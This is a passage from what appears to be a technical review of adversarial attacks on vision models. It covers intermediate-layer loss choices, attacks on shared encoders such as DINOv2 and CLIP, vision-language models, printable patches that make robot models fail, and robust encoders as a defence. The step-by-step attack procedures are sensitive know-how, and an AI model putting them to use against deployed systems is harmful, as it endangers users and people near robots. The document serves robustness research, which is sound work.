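Sweeps with other losses usually favour a middle layer even when surrogate and victim share the same classes. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, used a loss that estimates how much each activation value contributes to the score of the correct class. It requires a label. The attack works as follows:

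1. Make a series of images that fade from black to the clean image, 30 in the main setting.
2. For each of them, compute the gradient of the correct class's output with respect to every value in the target layer, and average these gradients.
3. Multiply each averaged gradient by the difference between that value for the perturbed image and for a black image. The product is the value's attribution.
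4. Change the pixels to lower the sum of the attributions.

This suppresses values that support the correct class and raises those that count against it. A cosine loss instead rewards any change in the activation's direction, regardless of which class the changed values support.

The sweep covered shallow, middle and deep layers of Inception-v3, a convolutional network. Attacks on the deep layers succeeded most often on Inception-v3 itself, while attacks on the middle layers transferred best to other models. Zhang, Wu and colleagues suggest that shallow features have too little influence on the output and that attacks on deep features overfit the surrogate, but they don't test either explanation separately.

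The main experiments used Mixed_5b, the first of Inception-v3's 11 Inception blocks. With a budget of 16/255, the attack fooled Inception-v3 on 98.1% of images and three other ordinary networks on 77% to 85%. A label loss with momentum (a running average of past gradients) fooled Inception-v3 on all images but the other three networks on only 33% to 41%. An attack that increases the Euclidean distance between activations fooled those three on 51% to 61%. The weighting of the activation values evidently matters a lot, so the best layer for one loss may not be the best for another.

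The Intermediate Level Attack shows the split between surrogate and transfer in more detail. Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, begin with an ordinary label-loss attack. It produces an image x₁, and the change in activation that x₁ causes at the target layer serves as a guide:

v = h(x₁) − h(x)

Then they start again from the clean image and look for a new perturbed image x₂ that maximises the dot product

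v · ( h(x₂) − h(x) )

The dot product rewards a large change in activation that roughly follows the guide. Unlike the cosine loss, which compares the clean and perturbed activations themselves and ignores their length, it compares two changes.

The next table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack, with a budget of 0.015 (about 4/255). The ordinary attack ran for 20 steps. The Intermediate Level Attack used 10 steps to find the guide and 10 more to follow it. "Other networks" is the average over the three networks that weren't the surrogate.

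| Surrogate | Target layer | Surrogate's accuracy | Other networks' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | none (ordinary attack) | 3.3% | 49.6% |
| ResNet18 | third of four block groups | 7.6% | 30.3% |
| SENet18 | none (ordinary attack) | 2.4% | 41.1% |
| SENet18 | third of four block groups | 7.9% | 28.5% |
| DenseNet121 | none (ordinary attack) | 2.6% | 45.3% |
| DenseNet121 | after the third of four dense blocks | 1.7% | 27.1% |
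| GoogLeNet | none (ordinary attack) | 0.9% | 53.5% |
| GoogLeNet | eighth of nine Inception blocks | 0.8% | 31.9% |

On the first three surrogates, attacks on the layers in the table transferred best, but attacks on other layers were better at fooling the surrogate itself. The best layers for that were ResNet18's last block group (1.8%) and the logits of SENet18 (2.3%) and DenseNet121 (0.8%). The result was less clear on GoogLeNet, where the eighth Inception block did almost as well in transfer as a much earlier layer, the pooling step after the second block, which reached 30.9%.

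In BIA's sweep, by contrast, perturbations trained on deep layers with its cosine loss transferred best among ImageNet networks. Overfitting is one possible reason. The other two attacks optimise a perturbation for each image separately and can exploit quirks of the surrogate's response to that image, while BIA's generator has to find changes that work across more than a million images. The use of labels and the choice of networks could also matter. Running a per-image cosine attack at the same layers as BIA would separate the effect of the loss from that of the generator.

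### A rule for choosing the layer

An attacker with no access to the victim can't simply try every layer on it. Huang and colleagues propose a rule that needs only the surrogate:

1. Run the Intermediate Level Attack once for each candidate layer.
2. For each resulting perturbation, go through all the layers and divide the length of the activation change by the length of the change that the ordinary attack causes there.
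3. Plot these ratios against depth. A perturbation aimed at a given layer often produces a peak at that layer.
4. Choose the latest layer that still has a peak.

A peak means that the ordinary attack changed that layer less than it could have. The peak disappears in the last few layers because the label loss already produces most of the possible change there.

The rule selected all the layers in the table above. With the ordinary attack as the guide, its choice was about one percentage point worse than the best layer on GoogLeNet and matched the best layer on the other surrogates. With another starting attack, the gap was sometimes larger. In the worst reported case, GoogLeNet's perturbations left DenseNet121 at 58.3% accuracy, while using the layer one step earlier would have left it at 51.0%.

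Huang and colleagues explain the best layer by two influences that favour later layers and one that works against the last few.

The first explanation concerns the angle of the guide. The ordinary attack's guide only approximates the change in activation that a perturbation fooling many networks causes at each layer. The angle between the two shrinks with depth, so the guide is more reliable in later layers. As a test, they replaced the guide with one from a perturbation that fools all four networks. Transfer improved, mostly at early layers, where the original guide was poor. But they measured transfer on the same four networks, so a better guide would have helped whether or not the explanation is right. The larger gain at early layers is stronger evidence.

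The other two influences involve linearity. An attack that follows a fixed guide treats the boundary between classes as flat, which is more accurate in later layers because fewer nonlinear steps remain before the output. In the last layers, however, the surrogate's boundary is nearly or exactly flat, while the boundary other networks share probably isn't, so the attack follows the surrogate too closely. To check this, Huang and colleagues added three linear layers near the end of ResNet18 in two versions, one with nonlinear functions between the added layers and one without. Transfer from the late layers fell less steeply with the nonlinear functions.

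Only part of this explanation applies to the cosine loss. The loss measures an angle from the clean activation that doesn't depend on any boundary, and it uses no guide that could point in the wrong direction. The argument that late layers reflect the surrogate's own boundary too closely could still apply, because the gradient from a late layer passes through nearly all of the surrogate to reach the pixels.

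### When a large change does little

A strong disturbance in a middle layer doesn't guarantee a wrong answer. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) examines why, using the Intermediate Level Attack as an example.

Suppose the guide is (3, 4). A change of (6, 8) points in the same direction and has a dot product of 50 with the guide. A change of (8.4, 6.3) is slightly longer and points about 16° away from the guide, but its dot product is 50.4. The second change therefore scores higher under the attack, although part of it is in a direction that nobody has shown to be harmful.

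To measure the effect, Li and colleagues used two versions of VGG-19 with identical layers up to the target and different layers after it. Both versions receive exactly the same changed activation, so any difference must come from the later layers. The changes found by the Intermediate Level Attack had a cosine of about 0.90 with the guide, which is an angle of 26°. Smaller changes that followed the guide exactly did more damage to the victim. (This cosine measures agreement with the guide. It isn't the cosine between clean and perturbed activations.)

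Their own attack, perturbation decay, keeps a label loss but computes it on a weakened version of the change:

h(x) + ( h(x + δ) − h(x) ) / γ

With γ = 10, the attacker searches for a δ that fools the classifier even when the later layers receive only a tenth of the change in activation. The full change is ten times longer in the same direction, so it is large and its direction has been tested with the label loss. In the VGG-19 test, this raised the victim's loss from 4.08 to 4.54, with a smaller change in activation than the Intermediate Level Attack had made.

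An attack with the cosine loss is more prone to this problem because the loss does not account for which directions affect the later layers.

Li and colleagues also varied the position at which they weaken the change. On ResNet-50, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, each of the first 11 positions, from the input stage to the tenth of 16 blocks, gave an average success rate above 53% over 13 victim networks. The position used in their main test, after the seventh block, reached 57.1%, compared with 22.4% for an ordinary label loss. Within that range, the choice of position changed the success rate by only a few percentage points, whereas the new way of computing the gradient added at least 30. Other attacks in the same comparison depended more on the position and did much worse at early layers.

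### Noise and the scale of activations

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation*, swept the layer at which they add random noise to the activation while computing the gradient. The noise keeps the attack from depending on exact details of the surrogate. They compute an ordinary label loss at the output, so their sweep doesn't vary the target layer of the loss.

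They tested six positions in each of two networks, with a pixel budget of 16/255, and measured average success on seven other networks.

| Surrogate | No added noise | Worst position | Best position |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 55.6% | 46.6% (first pooling step) | 61.9% (first convolution) |
| Visformer-S | 63.8% | 37.0% (start of stage 1) | 74.2% (start of stage 3) |

The shallowest position worked best on ResNet-50, but the best position was much deeper on Visformer-S, which combines convolution with transformer layers. These results don't support a general preference for shallow layers.

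ResNet-50's best and worst positions are almost next to each other. Only a batch normalisation and a ReLU separate the first convolution from the first pooling step, so the features can't have become much more specific to the surrogate in between. A likelier explanation is the scale of the activations, because the paper describes a single noise strength for the whole sweep, and noise that is small compared with the activations at one position may be large compared with those at the next. Setting the strength at each position in proportion to the typical size of the activations there would make the comparison fairer.

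A cosine loss avoids most of this scale problem, but layers still differ in other ways. On ResNet-152, the output of Conv2_3 has about 800,000 values and that of Conv5_3 about 100,000. A ReLU can leave one layer with many zeros and another with few, and some layers have a larger component common to all images. A cosine of 0.5 can therefore mean severe damage at one layer and very little at another. A sweep should compare layers by how often the victim model fails, not by how low the loss goes.

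### Choosing the best layer after the test

Most of these papers choose a layer by its results on the victim models and then report success on the same models, which makes the best layer look better than it is. If six layers are equally good and random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best of the six will score about 2.5 points above their average by luck alone.

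Variation of this size is realistic. Zhang, Li and colleagues repeated BIA, changing only the random seed, and one aircraft classifier's accuracy was 57.4% after one run and 61.5% after another. A gap of 2 or 3 points between layers could easily be due to chance, but the gaps of 15 and 37 points in the noise experiments are far too large for that.

Huang and colleagues' rule avoids the problem because it never uses the victim networks. The 2019 Activation Attack results support another solution, which is to choose the layer on one set of networks and report results on a second set.

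Comparisons between papers are harder still, because the attacks differ in more than their layers. The benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues keeps the surrogate, the budget, the number of steps and the test images the same. It classes most feature-level attacks as "advanced objective functions" and runs them with momentum unless they have their own optimisation procedure. Controlling for momentum is important because, on a label loss, momentum alone raises success from 36.5% to 57.9% on VGG-16 and from 7.5% to 14.5% on a vision transformer. GRA, which also changes only the gradient calculation, reaches 84.6% and 46.3%. A feature-level attack with momentum could therefore seem better than a label loss without it even if the target layer contributed nothing. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that some published attacks fail to beat established baselines under equal conditions.

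The experiments on perturbation decay include a smaller comparison of this kind, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 8/255. Average success over the 13 victims was 46.4% for the neuron-attribution attack, 47.0% for a later version of the Intermediate Level Attack, and 46.9% for a label loss with random resizing and padding. Using a middle layer therefore gave the first two attacks almost no advantage over a simple change to the input. Perturbation decay reached 57.1%, but this test comes from the paper that introduced it. None of the feature-level attacks in the comparison minimises the cosine between clean and perturbed activations. FG-UAP's transfer table covers only the last-layer feature, and the DINOv2 layer sweep tests an encoder rather than a classifier, so neither shows how the choice of layer affects a cosine loss on a classifier.

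### Similar models or the right layer

All these sweeps are based on the assumption that the choice of layer is one of the main influences on transfer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, emphasise what the surrogate and victim have in common. They used a plain PGD attack on a label loss, with no method for improving transfer, and compared victims with different kinds of robust training or other defences.

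Similar architecture did not reliably predict whether perturbations would transfer between networks. Transfer was poor between two networks of the same design when only one had robust training, and could be stronger between two robustly trained networks of different designs. Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that defences with similar training goals become sensitive to similar perturbations, so an attacker who breaks one public model may also be able to break private ones.

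They found the same pattern in purifiers, which filter, compress or regenerate an image to remove perturbations before a classifier receives it. Perturbations made against one purifier succeeded against others 80.4% of the time on average, with a budget of only 4/255. All the purifiers fed the same classifier, which makes transfer easier than between completely separate systems. But the shared classifier wasn't enough by itself to ensure transfer, because perturbations made against weak purifiers transferred poorly to stronger ones.

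The success of feature-level attacks also depends on the victim's training. The perturbation decay attack's perturbations, made on an ordinary ResNet-50, fooled a second ordinary ResNet-50 on 84.0% of images and an adversarially trained one on 11.4%. This gap of more than 70 points is far larger than the few points between the first 11 positions in the attack's layer sweep.

Part of the difference is that robust networks are harder to fool by any method, including a white-box attack. To allow for this, Wang, Zheng and colleagues divide the success rate of transferred perturbations by that of a white-box attack on the same victim. If a transferred perturbation fools a robust network 10% of the time and a white-box attack fools it 20%, the ratio is 0.5. An ordinary network with rates of 40% and 100% has a ratio of only 0.4, although the transferred perturbation fools it four times as often.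 None of the layer sweeps reports this ratio, so their averages give the most weight to whichever victims are easiest to fool.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues also warn about large budgets. At 16/255, a perturbation may cover up enough of the image to confuse many networks, even if they aren't sensitive to the same directions. The neuron-attribution and noise sweeps both used this budget. A layer could come out best in such a sweep because attacking it produces generally disruptive patterns, rather than because the surrogate and victim share its features. Repeating the sweep at 4/255, or requiring the victim to choose a particular wrong class, would help distinguish these two explanations.

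The evidence favours choosing a surrogate with training similar to the victim's before searching for the best layer. An attacker who can't find a close match could train against several surrogates at once. When Zhang, Li and colleagues trained BIA to target a middle layer in four networks together instead of VGG-16 alone, one bird classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 53.0% to 29.2%.

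## Attacks on a vision encoder that many systems share

Most developers of image systems now download a pretrained encoder like DINOv2 or CLIP instead of training an image model from scratch. They then add their own component, such as a linear classifier, a head that labels pixels, a language model that answers questions about the picture, or a controller for a robot arm. If the developers don't change the encoder's weights, systems that share an encoder compute the same activations for the same image, so a perturbation trained on that encoder can disrupt them all.

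The simplest argument for attacking the last layer applies across these systems, because their added components usually read that layer's output. But Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) note in *As Firm As Their Foundations* that some systems, such as the segmentation model SAN, take activations from selected earlier layers instead.

Attacking another task that uses the same encoder weights is close to a white-box attack, because the attacker has the gradients of everything up to the last layer. Attacking a system with a different encoder is much harder. Papers often use "transfer" for both.

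### A layer sweep on DINOv2

Pulfer and colleagues tested attacks on every layer of a shared encoder, the smallest DINOv2 model, which is a vision transformer with 12 layers and 384 numbers per token. They kept its weights fixed and trained one head for classification and another for segmentation on top of it, using photographs from the PascalVOC dataset. Their attack subtracts the average feature, computes the cosine between clean and perturbed tokens at the target layer, and lowers it with 50 steps of PGD. The budget is 8/255, and the root-mean-square change over the whole image is about 2.5 colour levels (a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels).

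The printed algorithm starts exactly at the clean image, where the gradient is zero, so the code presumably adds noise or takes signed steps.

The table gives classification accuracy in per cent and segmentation mIoU. "Final cosine" is the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed class tokens at layer 12, whichever layer the attacker targeted.

| Target layer | Class token: classification | Class token: segmentation | Class token: final cosine | Patch tokens: classification | Patch tokens: segmentation | Patch tokens: final cosine |
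|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3 | 81.4 | 1 | 96.3 | 81.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 64.5 | 51.5 | 0.5 | 49.9 | 38.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 51.5 | 41.0 | 0.4 | 56.6 | 45.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 27.1 | 30.5 | 0.1 | 18.7 | 21.3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 32.2 | 34.0 | 0.2 | 43.4 | 42.9 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 89.8 | 64.3 | 0.7 | 72.6 | 50.1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 91.1 | 63.9 | 0.6 | 60.7 | 42.6 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 82.4 | 61.2 | 0.5 | 38.5 | 32.5 | 0.2 |
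| 8 | 64.1 | 44.0 | 0.3 | 9.8 | 27.3 | 0.0 |
| 9 | 38.5 | 27.6 | 0.1 | 5.8 | 22.4 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 19.3 | 25.2 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 23.1 | 0.0 |
| 11 | 6.2 | 22.1 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| 12 | 7.5 | 19.1 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 11.5 | −0.3 |

Attacking the last layer through the patch tokens cuts classification accuracy from 96.3% to 0.1% and the segmentation score from 81.4 to 11.5, the lowest figures in the table. Attacking through the class token leaves classification accuracy slightly lower at layer 11 (6.2%) than at layer 12 (7.5%). The paper's main comparison gives 7.9% for what appears to be the same layer-12 attack, so results vary a little between runs, and a gap of about one point is weak evidence for preferring layer 11. Attacking layer 12 also lowers the segmentation score more.

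Targeting a deeper layer doesn't always make the attack stronger. Layer 3 is a fairly good target, while layers 5 and 6 are the worst for reducing classification accuracy with either kind of token. Pulfer and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps the attack failed to change the tokens' direction at those layers, or perhaps it succeeded and later layers corrected the damage. The cosine at the target layer would distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports only the cosine at layer 12. The loss could also be the cause. If a few coordinates are far larger than the rest in the middle of this network, they dominate the cosine, and the attack mostly changes those coordinates.

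A lower final cosine doesn't always mean more damage. Attacking the class token at layer 12 almost reverses it, to a cosine of −0.8, yet leaves more images correctly classified than the patch-token attack, which only reaches −0.3. One possible reason is that the classification head uses more than the class token. In a related test, Pulfer and colleagues represent each image by its class token concatenated with the average of its patch tokens. If the head uses the same combination, the loss for an attack on the class token alone covers only half of the head's input.

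Subtracting the average feature helped the attack less than one might expect from the geometry. On ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, it lowered accuracy under attack from 9.2% to 6.2% for the MAE encoder. For three other encoders, including the Base version of DINOv2, it lowered accuracy by half a point or less.

### Patch tokens or the class token

Attacking the patch tokens damaged classification more than attacking the class token at 10 of the 12 layers tested. Attacking both together was no better than attacking the patch tokens alone, leaving 2.0% accuracy rather than 0.1% in the main comparison.

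*VEAttack* found the same order in vision-language models, which generate text about an image. In the models it tested, an encoder turns the image into patch tokens, a small network called a projector converts each token into a form the language model accepts, and the language model processes the converted tokens together with the user's prompt. The class token usually isn't used. The attack runs 100 PGD steps on the cosine loss over the patch tokens of CLIP's "Large" vision transformer.

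The next table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with a budget of 4/255. CIDEr measures how closely a caption's wording matches human-written captions, VQAv2 is a set of questions about photographs, and POPE tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Tokens in the loss | COCO captions (CIDEr) | VQAv2 accuracy | POPE F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
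| No attack | 115.5 | 74.5 | 84.5 |
| Class token | 25.5 | 50.0 | 59.1 |
| Both | 10.5 | 42.0 | 46.0 |
| Patch tokens | 7.1 | 38.4 | 42.8 |

*VEAttack* also gives a mathematical argument for this choice. It begins by showing that the projector can't erase the damage. If the projector is a single weight matrix W and the attack changes the patch tokens by ΔZ, then

‖ΔZ · W‖ ≥ σ · ‖ΔZ‖

where σ is the smallest singular value of W, meaning the least that W can stretch any token. For LLaVA-1.5-7B the paper reports a σ of about 0.6. The change therefore reaches the language model at no less than 60% of its original size, although the bound doesn't establish that the language model will misread it.

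The argument then compares two attacks by how much they change the patch tokens. For n patch tokens,

(change caused by attacking the class token) / (change caused by attacking the patch tokens) ≤ (3 + small term) / √n

This CLIP model has 256 patch tokens, so √n is 16 and the ratio is at most about 0.19. The derivation traces the change in the class token back through one attention layer to the layer's inputs, then forward to the patch tokens. Each patch token receives only about 1/n of the change, so the total across all n tokens (the square root of the sum of squares) is proportional to 1/√n.

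This number depends on some doubtful assumptions:

- **Equal changes.** The derivation assumes that an attacker can change all 256 patch tokens, taken together, by the same total amount as the single class token. Nothing about a pixel budget guarantees this.
- **Even attention.** It assumes that every token gives nearly equal attention to all the others, whereas trained networks often concentrate on a few.
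- **A value matrix of norm 1.** The 3 comes from 2s + s², where s is the norm of one of the layer's weight matrices. The paper measures s at 1.23, which gives about 4 and raises the bound to 0.25.

Another problem is that the derivation puts most of the change into the class token's own earlier value. A vision transformer starts the class token from the same learned vector for every image, so changes to the pixels can reach it only through the patch tokens. A real attack on the class token must therefore disturb some patch tokens, probably more than the derivation allows. The measured results are better evidence for attacking patch tokens than the ratio is.

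### Cosine similarity or Euclidean distance

*VEAttack* compared three losses on the patch tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B's encoder. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, the caption score fell from 115.5 to 10.8 with cosine similarity, 46.9 with Euclidean distance and 70.0 with Kullback–Leibler divergence. This fits the paper's suggestion that a Euclidean loss may concentrate the change in a few dimensions, which would do little harm if the projector barely responds to them. Cosine similarity did the most damage in five of the six comparisons. The exception was VQAv2 at 4/255, where Kullback–Leibler divergence reduced accuracy to 33.2 and cosine similarity reduced it to 38.4.

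Hu and colleagues also found that cosine similarity works better than Euclidean distance. Their attack, Patch Representation Misalignment, computes a separate cosine for every token at every layer of a CLIP encoder and minimises the sum. It starts from random noise, takes 250 steps with a budget of 8/255, and randomly resizes the image during the attack. They tested the perturbations on CAT-Seg, a segmentation model that uses a CLIP encoder of the same "Base" design:

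| Loss on all layers | CAT-Seg mIoU on COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|
| No attack | 46.2 |
| Euclidean distance | 27.3 |
| Cosine of flattened activations | 12.1 |
| Separate cosine for each token | 4.2 |

Separating the tokens also helps, presumably because a few long vectors no longer dominate the loss. The benefit was much smaller for perturbations made on ConvNeXt, a convolutional CLIP encoder. On the segmentation model SED, for example, they reduced mIoU to 5.2 with the flattened loss and 4.4 with separate cosines.

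Hu and colleagues suspect that direction matters especially in CLIP because its training compares images and text by cosine similarity. To test this, they made perturbations on an encoder with the same architecture that was trained to classify ImageNet images instead. The cosine loss's advantage over Euclidean distance on CAT-Seg shrank from 23 points to 11. This fits their explanation, but the classifier was a poorer surrogate with either loss, which would also tend to narrow the gap.

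Attacks can also succeed with Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity. Zini and colleagues maximise the squared distance between the encoder's clean and perturbed outputs, with a perturbation budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. They attacked four vision-language models on 1,000 ImageNet images and had another language model judge whether the meaning of each image's description had changed. By this measure, 93.7% of attacks succeeded on Qwen2.5-VL, 93.0% on Phi-3.5-Vision, and 99.8% on both Granite-Vision and FastVLM. These rates would be easier to interpret with a control showing how often the judge finds a change after harmless noise.

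These results don't contradict each other, because the paper doesn't test a cosine loss and its budget is more than three times the larger budget in the LLaVA comparison. Forcing a model to give a particular description was much harder. When Zini and colleagues pulled the features towards those of a randomly chosen image, success at the same budget ranged from 2.0% on Phi-3.5-Vision to 41.2% on Granite-Vision.

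In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) used a Euclidean-distance loss on the encoder's output. With perturbations of only 2/255, it changed the classification of 96.5% to 98.1% of images on three vision transformers, though changing a label is easier than ruining a caption. They also attacked the attention matrix, which controls how much each token draws on the others, and found in preliminary tests that attacking the last layer worked slightly better than attacking earlier ones.

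### One perturbation, many tasks

An attack made for one task damages other tasks unevenly. On the small DINOv2 model, Pulfer and colleagues found that PGD on a segmentation loss reduced the segmentation score to 9.2 but left classification accuracy at 40.6%. The cosine attack on patch tokens reduced segmentation to 11.6 and classification to 0.1%. On the Base model, the cosine attack reduced segmentation to 7.5, compared with 8.9 for the attack made for segmentation, so an attacker doesn't always gain an advantage by knowing the task.

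The damage extends to quite different uses of an encoder. When a DINOv2 system searched for photographs of the same building, its mean average precision fell from 82.1 to 0.6 in the easiest setting. CLIP's accuracy at choosing the right description for an ImageNet-style photograph fell from 56% to 0.03%. Pulfer and colleagues also attacked the image encoder of PaliGemma, a vision-language model, without using its language model. PaliGemma's caption score dropped from 131.4 to 16.4. Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell only from 95.9% to 76.0%, but guessing alone would get many of those right.

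*VEAttack* shows a similar difference between captions and questions. These scores are averages over OpenFlamingo-9B and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5:

| Benchmark | No attack | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 104.8 | 9.8 | 5.8 |
| Flickr30k captions | 71.6 | 9.5 | 5.1 |
| TextVQA (questions about text in images) | 33.3 | 12.9 | 8.1 |
| VQAv2 | 66.2 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| POPE | 78.1 | 51.9 | 49.0 |

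The paper's main results are performance drops of 94.5% on COCO captions and 75.7% on TextVQA. The drop on VQAv2 is 45%. VT-Attack, an earlier attack on the encoder that ran for 1,000 steps, did better on VQAv2, reducing average accuracy to 26.5.

Question answering probably suffers less than captioning because the language model relies less on the image to answer questions. *VEAttack* measured attention inside the language model and found that the words of the user's instruction received an average of 0.47 during question answering and 0.35 during captioning, while the image tokens received 0.08 and 0.10. Hu and colleagues add that such models learn to guess likely answers from the wording of a question.

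Knowing the task helps an attacker lower question-answering scores. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on VQAv2 to 25.3 when it used the whole model's gradients and a loss made for that benchmark. The encoder attack reduced it to 38.4. But the APGD images made for VQAv2 did less damage to captioning, where the model scored 58.5 on them, compared with 7.1 on the encoder attack's images.

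Skipping the language model also saves a lot of computing time. *VEAttack* took 8.5 hours on the full COCO caption set, while a combination of attacks through the whole model took 41.9 hours. The slower combination was stronger, reducing the caption score to 3.1, compared with 7.1 for *VEAttack*. On Qwen2.5-VL, Zini and colleagues needed about 100 seconds for an image, while optimising through the full model had not produced a successful image after more than 20 minutes.

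### From one encoder to another

Retraining an encoder in effect produces a different one. Pulfer and colleagues made perturbations using public encoders and tested them on versions fine-tuned for ImageNet classes. Some versions were fine-tuned with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, and others had every weight retrained. The table shows accuracy on ImageNette under the cosine attack.

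| Encoder | Original weights | LoRA | All weights retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

Fine-tuning the encoder with LoRA gives little protection. Fully retraining it defeats most of the attack, but only as long as the attacker can't get the new weights or a closer surrogate model.

Transfer between separately trained encoders is usually weak too. Pulfer and colleagues attacked an encoder called iBOT with a larger perturbation, about 6.4 colour levels on average, and reduced its accuracy to 0.1%. On the same images, DINOv2's accuracy was 85.5%, 5 points below its clean accuracy. SIA, an attack procedure designed to transfer better, reduced DINOv2's accuracy to 39.2%. The same procedure with a label loss reduced it to 42.1%, so the procedure mattered far more than the choice between the two losses.

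Attacks transfer similarly weakly between vision-language models. *VEAttack* made perturbations on CLIP with a budget of 16/255. They cut MiniGPT-4's caption score from 96.7 to 55.2 but only slightly lowered the scores of mPLUG-Owl2 (132.3 to 124.9) and Qwen-VL (138.5 to 131.2), which use other encoders. Perturbations made on mPLUG-Owl2's encoder reduced its own score to 9.1 but left LLaVA-1.5-7B at 114.5, one point below its score on unperturbed images.

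Hu and colleagues had much more success between different CLIP encoders. When they tested perturbations made on the Base transformer against LLaVA, which uses the Large one, the caption score fell from 106.9 to 57.0 and question accuracy from 54.1 to 37.6. A surrogate with a different architecture sometimes worked better than a matching one. On ZegFormer, a segmentation model with a Base transformer, perturbations from the convolutional CLIP encoder reduced mIoU from 41.3 to 7.6, while those from the Base transformer reduced it to 9.1. Changing how the surrogate was trained weakened the attack more than changing its architecture. With a Base transformer trained to classify ImageNet, the attack on CAT-Seg left an mIoU of 24.4 instead of 4.2. This agrees with evidence from classifiers that similar training can matter more than similar architecture.

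The paper's test of single layers addresses whether the last layer is still the best target when the encoders differ. With the Base transformer as surrogate, attacking layer 6 worked better than attacking the last layer on all seven victims. SED, for example, scored 15.4 under the layer 6 attack and 23.8 under the last-layer attack. However, six of the seven last-layer figures also appear in another of the paper's tables, where they describe an attack on all layers without random resizing. One of the two rows was probably copied by mistake, so this comparison isn't reliable.

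With the convolutional surrogate, attacking the last layer worked better than attacking the middle one on all seven victims. That "middle" layer belongs to the network's first stage, though, so it may really be an early layer. With both surrogates, attacking every layer together was stronger than attacking either layer alone. Layer 6 of CLIP's Base transformer was a strong target, so the weakness of DINOv2's middle layers as targets isn't a general rule. But the attacks also differed in their budgets, number of steps and use of resizing.

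### Patches that disrupt robots

Vision-language-action models apply the same design to robots. An encoder and projector turn the camera image into tokens, and a language model turns those tokens and an instruction into movements. An attacker can't easily alter every pixel of a robot's camera image, so these studies use a visible square patch that someone could print and place in the scene. They limit the patch's area rather than how much each pixel can change.

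In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) optimise one patch for many images, using the image tokens after projection. The main term of their loss gives each clean token a lower cosine similarity to the perturbed token at the same position than to perturbed tokens at other positions. A smaller term changes the cosine similarities between the image tokens and the words of the instruction. The patch covers about 5% of the image.

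They tested it on LIBERO, a simulation with four groups of ten tasks. The table averages the failure rates over the four groups.

| Robot model | No patch | Random noise patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| π₀ | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |

On OpenVLA, the patch matched or slightly beat two earlier attacks that use the whole model's gradients. OpenVLA-OFT and π₀ also receive images from a camera on the robot's wrist, which may help them resist the patch, but they differ from OpenVLA in other ways too.

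*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that does not need the robot's own encoder. The attacker has only the public vision-language model from which the developers made the robot model. This attack too targets tokens after the projector, because the language model receives these as input. Its visual loss combines a comparison across positions, like the one above, with the ordinary cosine between clean and perturbed tokens at the same position. The comparison across positions scrambles which token belongs where, and the ordinary cosine then keeps pushing tokens away from their clean directions.

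Patches made this way substantially reduced the success rates of robot models that the attacker never accessed. The effect was strongest on tasks that require locating an object precisely. It nearly vanished when the robot's training had greatly changed the original model's representations, and when the part that produces movements refined them over many steps. A fair measure of the effect has to account for the patch blocking part of the view. A plain grey patch of the same size lowered OpenVLA's average success rate from 68.8% to 48.2%, about as much as random noise did.

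### Robust encoders as a defence

If the encoder is the shared weakness, a robust encoder could protect every system built on it. *VEAttack* tested this with TeCoA and FARE, two versions of CLIP adversarially trained with a budget of 4/255. The table shows caption scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B with each encoder, under attacks with a budget of 8/255. The rows show which encoder the attacker used to make the perturbations.

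| Attacker's encoder | System with CLIP | System with TeCoA | System with FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 92.2 | 100.4 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 54.5 | 48.6 |

Perturbations made on ordinary CLIP have almost no effect on systems with a robust encoder. Perturbations made on the robust encoder do much more damage, though less than an attack on CLIP does. Using a robust encoder also reduces quality on clean images, by about 13 points with FARE and 27 with TeCoA.

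The FARE system scores 48.6 when the attacker uses FARE's own gradients but 25.1 when the perturbations come from TeCoA. A white-box attack should do at least as well as one from another encoder, so the cosine attack on FARE evidently failed to find much stronger perturbations within the same budget. The 48.6 overstates FARE's robustness. OpenFlamingo shows the same pattern, with scores of 36.4 and 22.6.

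Robust encoders also make better surrogates. With a budget of 16/255, perturbations made on FARE reduced MiniGPT-4's caption score to 8.9, compared with 55.2 for those made on CLIP, and Qwen-VL's to 101.4, compared with 131.2. *VEAttack* argues that a robust encoder ignores small, fragile patterns, so the attacker has to find changes that disturb the image's content more deeply, and these also affect other encoders. Publishing a robust encoder may therefore protect the systems that adopt it while giving attackers a better tool against other systems.

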